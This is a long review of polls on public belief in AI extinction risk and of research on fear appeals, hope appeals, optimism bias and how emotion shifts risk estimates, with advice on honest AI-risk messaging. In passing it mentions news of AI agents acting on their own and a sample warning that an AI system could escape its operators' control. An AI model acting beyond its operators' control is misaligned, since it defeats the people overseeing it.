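Unprompted awareness has grown much more. The Observatory's figures are 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in summer 2026. With samples of 300, each figure could be off by about five points by chance, but chance would rarely produce a ten-point rise. The participants come from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take surveys, and may follow technology news more closely than other Americans, so the level is less reliable than the trend. A writer in 2022 had to introduce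 the idea of extinction from AI to almost everyone, but about a third of a similar audience now mentions it unprompted.

### Expecting AI to take other people's jobs

Optimism bias is the tendency to think bad events are less likely to happen to oneself than to others, or less likely than they actually are. The psychologist Neil Weinstein drew attention to it in 1980 by asking 258 college students to compare their own chances of 42 life events with their classmates'. On average, the students thought they were less likely than their classmates to experience the bad events and more likely to experience the good ones.

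Polls on AI and work show a similar gap. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. A year earlier the figures were 56% and 21%. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 54% were confident that they could tell whether a person or an AI had made something online, while 21% were confident that others could. Yet 56% said they had mistaken something made by AI for something real.

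Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that the usual way of measuring optimism bias can find it where none exists. If a disease will strike five people in 100 and everyone already knows whether they will get it, the 95 who won't get it correctly rate their risk as below average, and the other five correctly rate theirs as far above it. On a scale from −3 to +3, the 95 tick −1 because their risk is only slightly below average, and the five tick +3 because the scale stops there. The group's average is (95 × −1 + 5 × 3) ÷ 100 = −0.8, so the group looks optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. Small samples add to the problem, because a random sample of 20 people would include nobody with the disease about 36% of the time, and then every answer would be "below average".

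Weinstein and other defenders reply that the objection applies to group comparisons, and that researchers can instead compare each person's estimate with that person's measured risk or later outcome. Weinstein's second experiment also counts against a purely statistical explanation. Students who read other students' lists of factors affecting their chances became less optimistic, though their optimism did not disappear. If the scale alone had produced the optimism, reading the lists should not have reduced it. The objection still applies strongly to rare events when researchers only ask people to compare their risk with the average person's.

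The jobs polls are weaker evidence of bias than Weinstein's experiments. If AI is going to remove one job in ten, everyone can correctly predict fewer jobs while nine workers in ten correctly expect to keep theirs. Answers about one's own job also depend on the question's wording. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or having their hours cut, which is a milder event than a job becoming obsolete. A proper test would ask each worker for the probability that they will lose their job to AI by a certain date, and for the share of all workers who will. If the individual probabilities averaged 5% while the same people expected 15% of workers to lose their jobs, their answers taken together would be inconsistent, and a message that made the danger more personal might make their estimates more accurate.

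In the Yahoo/YouGov sample, 53% thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity, but only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, even though they could not expect to survive human extinction. Some may expect to die before it happens, but that can't explain why only 47% expected a mostly negative effect on humanity. At least 6% of the sample must have thought destruction likely without calling AI's effect on humanity mostly negative.

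### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, a wave of fear messages reached the public outside any experiment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios, the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon, put the risk of extinction at over 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top US companies to cooperate on slowing down.

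Comparing polls from before and after does not give a valid measure of the effect, because the questions differ. Belief in the danger would seem to have more than doubled between Jain's 27% in early June and Politico's two thirds in September. Concern would seem to have fallen in Quinnipiac's polls, where 80% were concerned about AI in March and 73% were concerned about its threat to human survival in September.

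Quinnipiac did repeat one question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in late September, a difference well within the margin of error. That share had risen 11 points in the year before March, so the warnings didn't visibly add to the rise. However, a person can become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about AI's effect on their daily life. The six months between the polls also included a summer of news about AI agents acting on their own, which the Observatory's author suspects helped to raise awareness.

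The warnings also had no control group, and the people who saw Coxon's post were probably more worried than average already. In Politico's poll, 26% of respondents thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. A pollster who happened to be interviewing when the news broke could compare answers from the days just before and just after. This would remove most of the effect of slower trends, but it couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the press coverage, the rebuttals and other events that week.

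Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% could also have reassured some people. In the Politico poll, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Adopting Hubinger's estimate would have made anyone in the first group who meant a probability near 100% much less worried, and it would have made the second group more worried. If both groups had adopted it, the national average might have stayed the same even though a large part of the public had changed its mind.

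## How fear and hope alter an estimate of risk

Someone who raised their estimate of extinction risk because Evan Hubinger put it above 10% was responding to information from a person who works on the problem. Emotion can change an estimate without providing such information. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this, which lead to different predictions about whether a frightened or hopeful person will judge a danger more accurately.

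### Judging a danger by how it feels

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging how risky or beneficial a thing is by how good or bad it feels. Researchers proposed it to explain why people see riskier things as less beneficial. Most people, for example, rate X-rays and vaccines as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as the reverse. In reality, risk and benefit tend to rise together, if only because people don't tolerate activities that are both dangerous and useless.

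Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argued that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one general feeling about it. A rival explanation was that people weigh the pros and cons and report the net result, whether they are asked about risk or benefit. To test between these explanations, the researchers put some subjects under time pressure, which should hamper calculation more than feeling. They asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants, and gave half the students about five seconds per rating. For each item, they calculated the correlation between risk and benefit across the students, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. It averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. When they instead calculated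 the correlation within each student's own ratings, the gap between the groups was smaller and fell just short of significance.

Their second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. They asked 213 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each. A text about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered the average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although it made no claim about benefits. But the texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction only half of the time, and when they did, the other rating moved the opposite way in 45% of cases.

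Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and again found a strong inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Texts about high risk lowered perceived benefit by about one point out of ten, and texts about high benefit lowered perceived risk by about 0.6. But texts that played down the benefits did not raise perceived risk, so telling people that AI is overhyped probably won't make it seem riskier. Neither team showed that feeling caused these effects. People may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and answer accordingly.

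A hope appeal can distort an estimate of danger without mentioning danger. An article about the medicines that AI could discover contains no evidence about whether operators will keep control of their systems, yet readers may come away thinking that loss of control is less likely. Benefit and danger may even go together, because a system that can design medicines may also be able to help someone design poisons. People who judge a technology's risk by how much they like it will also rank dangers wrongly when the technology they like more is the more dangerous one, so their discrimination suffers as well as their calibration.

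### Moods that spread to unrelated dangers

Feelings about one thing can also affect judgements of another. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published four studies in which people read a short newspaper-style report and then estimated how often various misfortunes occur. A report of a tragic death raised the estimates generally. An account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates of homicide no more than estimates of natural disasters, although Johnson and Tversky had expected the largest rises for dangers similar to the one in the report. A happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount.

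If fear works like this, a frightening message raises every estimate by roughly the same amount. That can improve or worsen calibration, depending on where people started, but it cannot improve discrimination. Experimenters can check for this effect by asking readers about unrelated risks. If a message about AI also raises their estimates of house fires and food poisoning, it has probably changed their mood and taught them little about AI.

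Fear of one risk may not always raise estimates of unrelated risks. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, analysed a survey of 973 Americans from November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. People who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher probabilities to terror-related events than people further away, but not to flu, violent crime or death from any cause. This is a weak test of Johnson and Tversky's result, because distance is a poor measure of fear and its relation to judged terror risk was slight. That relation held among men but not among women.

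### Why fear and anger can have opposite effects

Johnson and Tversky's result implies that all unpleasant feelings should raise estimates of risk. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner developed appraisal-tendency theory, which predicts that fear and anger will have different effects because each goes with a different view of the situation. Frightened people see it as uncertain and out of their control, while angry people feel surer of what happened and more in control. People then carry the view that goes with their emotion over to later events.

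Lerner and Keltner (2001) tested the theory in four studies, reported in *Fear, anger, and risk*. In the largest, 601 students compared their own chances of various life events with other people's. The more fearful students were more pessimistic, while the angrier ones, much like happy students, were more optimistic. In another study, they found that the difference was clearest for ambiguous events, where people could not easily judge how certain or controllable the outcome was. In the last study, they made participants fearful or angry and again found opposite effects.

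The November 2001 survey was also an experiment, and its scale made it the best-known test of the theory. The researchers randomly assigned people to an anger, fear or sadness group. Participants wrote about what in the attacks made them feel that emotion, then saw a picture and heard a recording meant to strengthen it. The fear group's material warned about anthrax and bioterrorism, the anger group's showed people celebrating the attacks, and the sadness group's featured a pregnant widow. Everyone then estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each of eight events would happen within a year. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Lerner and colleagues (2003) found that fear raised the estimates and anger lowered them.

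Two features of the design limit what a writer can conclude from the experiment. It had no calm group, so it is better evidence of the gap between frightened and angry people than of how far fear moves anyone from a neutral state. The fear group also received information about the danger itself. A warning about anthrax might reasonably raise someone's estimate of the chance that they will need antibiotics for anthrax, which was one of the eight events, even if it left them calm.

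Unlike most experiments on emotion, this one can be checked against events. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), respondents put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. The lower figure implies that about 57 million Americans would be affected, and nothing close to that happened. Because these estimates were far too high, fear made people less accurate and anger made them more accurate, although the angry people had learned nothing that justified a lower estimate. A second wave of attacks would have reversed these effects on accuracy.

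Anger can also produce its own errors. Baruch Fischhoff, who led the follow-up research, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that angry people may overrate the chance that anti-terror programmes will succeed. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) surveyed the same respondents a year later. Their emotions still predicted their estimates, and hindsight had distorted their memory of what they had expected. An experimenter who wants to know what readers believed before a message therefore has to ask them before they see it, because they can't reliably report it afterwards.

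Later evidence has weakened the case that anger lowers people's estimates of how likely bad events are. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of the 2001 studies with 780 Americans online. As in the original, fearful people were less optimistic overall and angry people were more optimistic. But the angry people were optimistic about good events, such as a sudden rise in income, and were roughly as pessimistic as fearful people about bad events, such as cancer or a car accident. Fear also had no clear link with willingness to gamble. Chambers, the editor who oversaw the peer review, titled the published assessment *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (2024).

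The replication measured people's lasting tendency to feel an emotion, whereas the 2001 survey aroused emotions on the spot, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a writer should not count on anger to lower readers' estimates of risk. Jacob Coxon's resignation post could have made readers angry as easily as afraid, and these studies don't firmly establish whether anger would have raised or lowered their estimates of catastrophe.

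The evidence on hope is thinner. The affect heuristic predicts that hope lowers estimates of danger because it feels good. Appraisal-tendency theory predicts that hope sometimes acts like fear, because hopeful people are also uncertain and not fully in control. Lu and colleagues found neither pattern. Hopeful people expected more good events, but after the researchers controlled for happiness, hope had no detectable link with expectations about bad ones. One reviewer asked for a further test of whether the link was absent or just too small to detect. If the result holds for hope that a message arouses, a hope appeal could make people more confident that AI will bring cures without changing how likely they think a disaster is.

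In a series of experiments with over 1,900 people, Alempaki and co-authors prompted participants to think of a good or bad experience and found no systematic effect on how much risk they then took. They also doubted that fear explained earlier results. The experiments tested choices rather than beliefs, but they are a reason not to expect large effects from brief emotional cues.

### Vivid outcomes and small probabilities

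Probability neglect, named by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the tendency to respond to how bad or good an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) applies the idea to terrorism, arguing that after an attack the public focuses on the harm another could do and hardly considers how likely it is.

The standard experiments come from a 2001 paper by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the payment by less than half. To avoid losing $20, the median answers were $1 and $18. In a companion experiment, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they were certain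 to get what they chose, 30% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 65% did. This suggests that hope, like fear, can make people neglect probability.

The kiss result did not replicate in Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories in many countries repeated well-known experiments. Among more than 7,000 people, in results published in 2018, the kiss was no more popular at a 1% chance than at certainty. This doesn't refute the shock experiment, which the project did not repeat, but it removes the evidence most relevant to hope appeals.

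Other evidence suggests that people disregard likelihood when they set priorities. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) studied how people would divide an anti-terrorism budget. Their priorities followed how severe an attack would be and how upsetting they found it, and were largely independent of its likelihood.

All these results concern prices, choices and budgets. Someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may know that the chance is 1%. Probability neglect can therefore change what people do without changing the accuracy of their estimates, and an experimenter who asks only for estimates would miss it.

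Vividness could also distort the estimates themselves. A simple model makes the consequences clear. Suppose a reader partly replaces an estimate with whatever number the feeling would suggest:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × a

Here a is the estimate that feeling alone would produce, and w is the weight the reader gives to it, from 0 to 1. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that losses from AI-assisted fraud will double within a few years, and a 5% chance that an AI system will shut down the national power grid in the same period. A graphic story about a blackout then makes the grid failure feel 80% likely. If w is 0.5, the new estimate for the grid failure is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80%, or 42.5%. The estimate for fraud is still 40%, so the reader now thinks the blackout is more likely. A general rise in mood would have affected both estimates and left their order unchanged.

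The model also implies that vividness distorts estimates most when the true probability is smallest, because the feeling can then move the estimate furthest. Even calm specialists find very small probabilities hard to handle. Fischhoff and colleagues wrote that the worst terrorist attack in American history had physically injured "very roughly, 0.00001%" of the population. That would be about 30 people, but the attacks killed nearly 3,000.

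### Whether anxiety makes people learn

Political scientists have made a more favourable case for fear. Affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in 2000, holds that people mostly rely on habit in politics, voting for their usual party and not looking for new information. When something unfamiliar and threatening makes them anxious, they stop relying on habit, pay attention and look for facts. If this is right, fear could improve discrimination, unlike the mechanisms described so far, because someone who reads about AI may learn that one danger is more likely than another.

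Experiments support parts of the theory. During a 1998 election campaign in Massachusetts, Ted Brader showed people political advertisements with the same script but different music and images. Frightening versions made viewers rely less on their existing loyalties and more on their current opinions of the candidates. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues reported in 2008 that anxious people looked for more information about candidates online and learned more about them.

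Brader also found that frightening advertisements were more persuasive, but people who have let go of their habits will move towards a false claim as well as a true one. Anxious people also don't search for information evenly. Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson (2014) asked some participants to list their worries about immigration and then let everyone browse news stories on the subject. The worried participants read more of the threatening stories, remembered them better and agreed with them more. Someone who reads only the alarming half of a balanced set of articles will overestimate the risk, even if everything they read is true. Experts disagree so widely about AI that a biased search can find support for almost any estimate of the risk.

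Part of the theory's original support came from surveys in which anxious voters relied less on party loyalty. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz argued in 2008 that the causation could run the other way, since people may report anxiety about a candidate because they already dislike that candidate. Random assignment, as in Brader's experiments, avoids this objection. But those experiments tested what people learned about politicians, and it is easier to learn a candidate's policies than to estimate the risk of a rare disaster well. The theory makes it plausible that fear can make people better informed, but the research behind it has not yet shown that frightened people estimate probabilities more accurately.

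### The dispute between Sunstein and Roeser

Sunstein concludes from the research on probability neglect that strong emotion makes people think less about how likely a harm is. In one of his experiments, law students said how much they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from drinking water. The risk was ten times as large for some students as for others, and this difference affected their answers less when the cancer was described in gruesome terms. Sunstein therefore wants governments to rely on specialists who compare costs, benefits and probabilities, rather than follow public alarm. But he accepts that fear is itself a harm, and that a government may have good reason to reduce it.

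Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, argues that emotions such as sympathy, indignation and fear are not just a source of error, but can be a way of perceiving what matters morally in a risk. A number for expected deaths leaves out who bears the danger, who profits from it, and whether the people exposed to it agreed. Someone who feels indignant that a company is taking a 1% risk with other people's lives may have noticed something that the 1% does not include. Roeser accepts that emotions can be biased and that people need science for the quantities, but recommends reflecting on emotions and comparing them with other people's instead of excluding them.

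Much of the disagreement is about what a judgement of risk is. Sunstein's argument is stronger if it is an estimate of how likely a harm is, because no concern for fairness or consent could make 20% a reasonable estimate of one's own chance of being caught up in a terrorist attack in 2002. If it is a judgement of whether a risk is acceptable, Roeser is right that probability alone can't settle it, and that a person who rejects a small risk has not necessarily misjudged its size.

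Roeser's argument still does not explain the budget results. Whatever makes an attack unjust, preventing a likelier one prevents more injustice, so people who care about fairness should also give more money to the likelier threat. McGraw and colleagues' participants largely failed to do so. The argument does matter for how researchers score AI messages. Suppose someone reads a warning and still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but now thinks it wrong for companies to run that risk without public consent. Researchers who asked only how "worried" or "concerned" people are would record a rise in alarm, and could not distinguish this reader from one whose estimate had jumped to 30%.

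## Writing a fear appeal: how much threat, and what remedy to offer

After reading a frightening article about AI, one person might write to a politician. Another might decide that the subject is exaggerated and lower their estimate of the risk without any new evidence. The extended parallel process model, published by the communication researcher Kim Witte in 1992, predicts when people will react in each way.

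### The threat first, then the remedy

According to the model, people first judge the threat by its severity (how bad the harm would be) and their susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, explains that if the threat seems small, people ignore the message and never consider the remedy. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and then judge the remedy by its response efficacy (whether it works) and their self-efficacy (whether they can carry it out).

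People who trust the remedy try to control the danger, for instance by looking for information or planning to get vaccinated. Those who don't trust it try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing down the threat, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. Witte's model keeps Janis and Feshbach's idea that frightened people become defensive, but attributes this to a weak remedy and not simply to too much fear.

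Suppose three parents read the same warning that an AI system could escape its operators' control. The first thinks this could never affect the family and stops reading. The second is frightened, believes compulsory testing would help, and writes to a representative. The third is just as frightened but believes no government can control AI companies, and so decides that the specialists must be exaggerating, because that belief is less distressing.

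### What happens on average

Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.29 in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Their data came from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in 248 separate samples. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 0.22 to 0.35.

Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they included an efficacy statement, an assurance that the recommended action works or that people can do it, and 0.21 when they didn't. An effect of 0.43 means that about 67% of the people who saw the message scored above the comparison group's average. Messages without an efficacy statement still moved people in the intended direction, though some theorists had predicted they would backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals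 reliably backfired. But the results varied far more between samples than chance would explain, so a positive average doesn't guarantee that any particular message will work.

Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level of threat with the middle one in 21 samples from experiments that tested at least three levels. The difference in persuasion was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. On this evidence, going beyond a moderate level of threat does not make an appeal more persuasive on average, although the interval is wide enough to include a modest gain or loss.

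The kind of threat may matter more than the amount. Messages that stressed severity alone had an average effect of 0.23, while those that stressed both severity and susceptibility had an average effect of 0.39. The change in wording can be small. In one of the experiments, some women read that one woman in fourteen would develop breast cancer, and others read the same figure followed by "You also run that risk!" A woman learns little from that sentence about her own chance of breast cancer, which may be above or below the average. With human extinction, everyone alive at the time faces the same danger, so a writer who gives the chance of the event can honestly add that it applies to the reader, as long as the writer does not exaggerate that chance to make the threat feel closer.

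Warnings about AI often mention death, as did the messages read by 89 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed. Terror management theory, which concerns how people cope with the knowledge that they will die, implies that such messages should work better for some kinds of advice than for others, and better after a delay. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support for none of these predictions and concluded that mentioning death made no special difference. Their figures do contain a weak hint that it makes a message less effective. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the others. The confidence intervals overlapped slightly, so the two averages did not count as different under the strict rule the analysts used, and the pattern was inconsistent at longer delays. Nothing in the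 data suggests that mentioning death makes a message more effective.

Frightening people is much easier than persuading them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by d = 1.00 but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30. Road safety shows a similar gap. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 13 experiments, found a strong effect on fear (a correlation of 0.64). But the 27 driving samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis had an average effect of only 0.11 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the confidence interval included zero.

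### The dispute over whether fear appeals work

A group of Dutch psychologists reads the evidence much less favourably. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, argued that the literature is so inconsistent because its methods are flawed. They accepted only experiments that measured what people did afterwards and varied threat and efficacy independently, with one group for each combination of high or low threat and high or low efficacy. Only six studies qualified. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). In an article on Sciencer (2016), one of the three said that earlier reviewers had included studies too leniently.

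Gerjo Kok and four colleagues went further in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence: the false belief in fear appeals* (2018). They concluded that the evidence does not show that fear appeals have positive effects, and that frightening people changes their behaviour only in rare circumstances. John Malouff, in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, summarises their case as the claims that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals work on people who doubt their own ability to change, and that smokers, the target of many of these messages, have little confidence that they can quit.

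White and Albarracín replied in the same year that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. The 2015 meta-analysis, which Albarracín had worked on, supports them: messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility had a clear effect on behaviour, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.63. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, pointed to evidence from outside the laboratory. In a 2016 trial led by Brewer, 40% of smokers whose cigarette packs carried pictures of the harm tried to quit within four weeks, against 34% of those whose packs carried only text. Both groups saw warnings, so the trial shows only the effect of making a warning more vivid.

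The two camps disagree partly because they count different experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, whereas Kok's group cares whether the audience believes the remedy works. People who already know that tetanus injections work don't need to be told. The average effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement may therefore come largely from people who already trusted the remedy, and it does not refute Kok.

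But six studies are also too few to show that threat has no effect on people who doubt the remedy. Peters and colleagues' overall estimate of threat's effect on behaviour, from eight comparisons, was 0.11. Its interval runs roughly from −0.07 to 0.29, which includes zero and, only just, the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found.

The camps also count different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one figure, while Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour. A medium-to-large change in intentions typically produces only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, so an average that includes intentions will probably overstate how much people's behaviour changes.

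Both sides of the debate over fear appeals accept that threat has at best a small effect on people who doubt the remedy, unless the message also persuades them that the remedy works. Peters and colleagues therefore advise using a threatening message only after pilot tests have shown that it strengthens belief in the remedy.

None of these meta-analyses measures how accurately people judge risk, although some record whether people felt more at risk. Witte and Mike Allen found in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) that strong fear appeals make people rate a danger as more severe and more likely to affect them, but they did not compare those ratings with the true risk. Frightening messages can also lower people's estimates of their risk, as they did in two studies cited in *Threatening communication* (2014), an interview study by Peters, Ruiter and Kok. A warning about AI that had this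 effect would make people less accurate if they already underestimated the danger.

### Assuring people that the remedy works

Efficacy statements can address self-efficacy or response efficacy, and most earlier analysts had combined the two. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated them in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. They counted only effects on intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31, and the table shows how it varied with the information about the remedy in the message.

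| Content of the fear appeal | Whether the action works (response efficacy) | Whether people can do it (self-efficacy) |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| No mention | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Doubt | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Assuring people that the action works roughly doubled the effect, while assuring them that they could do it made no difference. This contradicts Witte's model, which requires both. But the evidence on self-efficacy is thin. Only one study in the set varied self-efficacy information independently of response efficacy information. The researchers suggest that experimenters may have written weaker assurances about ability than about the remedy. The low figure for messages that cast doubt on people's ability comes from ten comparisons.

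Bigsby and Albarracín then looked at the 19 comparisons in which experimenters varied the efficacy information in a frightening message. Adding response efficacy alone had an effect of 0.73, and adding both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an effect of 0.81, but chance could easily explain the difference. These figures are close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for efficacy under high threat, even though the two teams disagree about fear appeals in general. They probably overstate what a writer would gain by adding an assurance to an ordinary warning, because some of the comparison messages told people that the action was difficult or ineffective.

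The analyses suggest that a writer whose message is already moderately frightening should work on the remedy and leave the threat as it is. Peters and colleagues interviewed 33 people involved in Dutch health campaigns, including campaign developers, politicians and advertising professionals, and found that many thought it was enough to mention the recommended behaviour. One advertising professional defended a picture of blackened lungs by saying that smokers can do something about it by quitting. A warning about AI that ends with "write to your representative" has the same weakness, since it names an action without giving any reason to think it would help.

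### When the remedy depends on other people

In most of these experiments, the person who gets the vaccine or uses the condom is also the person it protects. But a letter to a representative about AI reduces the danger only if enough other people write, the legislature passes the bill, inspectors enforce it and their tests catch dangerous systems. A reader may accept that a testing law would work and still doubt that it will pass, so collective efficacy is as important as response efficacy. Self-efficacy is rarely the obstacle, because nearly everyone knows how to write a letter.

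Almost all the evidence concerns remedies that individuals carry out, and 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health. The closest comparison to AI is the environment, where one person's efforts also achieve little. Messages about the environment had an average effect of only 0.06 on intentions and behaviour, compared with 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight. This might be because the remedy depends on other people. But messages about dental hygiene and driving, where people can protect themselves, also had low average effects, of 0.10 and 0.13, and only 11 comparisons concerned the environment. Writers should still not expect a warning about AI to work as well as a warning about cancer.

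Asking for a change in policy may provoke less resistance than aiming a message at individuals. *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024) describes an online experiment that compared climate messages of both kinds. The messages aimed at individuals made people feel that their freedom was under threat and aroused more reactance, the resistance people feel when someone tries to restrict their choices. More threatening messages frightened people more, but the level of threat did not detectably change the difference in reactance between the two kinds of message.

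The wording of the request matters too. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that language that threatens people's freedom, such as an order with no alternative, increased anger and reactance by the equivalent of about d = 0.4. People who became angrier were also less persuaded. Stressing gains rather than losses made no detectable difference to reactance. A writer can therefore describe the danger plainly without provoking this kind of resistance, as long as the message leaves people free to decide what to do.

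Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than for actions they must repeat, such as exercising (0.43 against 0.21). Writing a letter before a vote is a one-time action, unlike following AI policy for years. Experimenters didn't assign the kind of action at random, so other differences between vaccination and exercise could explain the result. A one-time action is also easy to turn into a specific plan like the one that helped in the tetanus experiment.

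### Describing a remedy that may fail

Bigsby and Albarracín advise writers always to assure people that the remedy works. That assurance is true for a vaccine with a long record of success, but it would be a guess for a law on AI testing that no country has tried. A message that included it could describe the danger accurately and still leave people with a false belief about the remedy.

The invented panel from the example in which one warning was written twice shows how large the error can be. The panel puts the chance of a major accident at 5%, or 2.5% with compulsory testing. If q is the chance that the testing bill becomes law, the overall chance of an accident is

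5% − q × 2.5%

Suppose a letter-writing campaign would raise q from 30% to 40%. The chance of an accident would then fall by a quarter of a percentage point, from 4.25% to 4%. A writer who promises readers that their letters will "cut the danger in half" claims a reduction of 2.5 points, ten times as much. One letter among thousands would contribute only a tiny part of the quarter-point. That gives people who consider only their own safety almost no reason to write, but the reduction would protect everyone an accident could harm.

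An honest version of the request could read like this, with the details of the vote invented as well:

> The panel thinks compulsory outside tests would cut the chance of a major accident from one in twenty to about one in forty. Tests will miss some faults, so some danger would remain. A similar bill fell four votes short last year, and this one may fail too. Your letter is unlikely to decide the vote by itself, but several undecided representatives have asked to hear from voters. If you think the bill is worth passing, you can write to your representative before the vote on 12 May.

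The message gives reasons to believe that testing would help and that people acting together could get the bill passed, and it offers a single action with a date. It also mentions that each step could fail. The narrow defeat is the most useful detail because it is evidence about whether letters can matter, whereas "together we can do this" is only encouragement.

Admitting doubt about the remedy will probably make a message less persuasive, but perhaps by less than writers fear. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy had an average effect of 0.23, lower than the 0.35 for messages with an assurance but no worse than the 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether the remedy worked. One of the messages that cast doubt included the true warning that people can catch HIV "even while using a condom". An honest writer would include that and add that condoms greatly reduce the risk. But the figure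 of 0.23 comes from only 17 comparisons, and Bigsby and Albarracín caution against drawing conclusions from it. They also found no study of messages that told people they were able to act but cast doubt on whether the action would work. Most people who read about AI are in roughly that situation, since they can easily write a letter but have good reason to doubt that it will work.

Pilot tests can show whether readers understand an honest message as well as whether it encourages them. A writer could ask a small group how likely they think the bill is to pass and how much danger would remain if it did. If they answer that the bill would remove the danger, the message has raised perceived response efficacy beyond what the panel's estimate supports. The writer should then correct it, even though the more hopeful version would probably persuade more people.

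When specialists doubt that any available law would reduce the danger much, a writer can recommend a smaller measure with a more certain result, such as requiring companies to report serious AI accidents to a regulator. This rule would give the regulator information it now lacks, but it might not make a catastrophe less likely. If the writer makes that clear, people can support the rule for what it would do without changing their estimate of the danger.

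## Choosing between fear and hope: evidence from climate messages

A writer who can honestly offer only a modest remedy must still decide whether to mainly frighten people or encourage them. The largest experiments relevant to this choice are about climate change, which, like AI risk, is a problem no reader can do much about alone.

### How a message produces hope

According to Chadwick's persuasive hope theory, readers judge both an opportunity and a remedy, and if they doubt any part of either, they feel no hope. Worthington gives the example of a message that asks people in Utqiaġvik, a town in northern Alaska, to preserve the night sky by turning off their porch lights. Someone in Florida might accept that this is possible but feel no hope, because the outcome doesn't matter to them.

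Under the theory, the wording of a message can also change people's intentions directly, rather than through hope. So when a hope appeal works, it is hard to tell whether hope was the reason.

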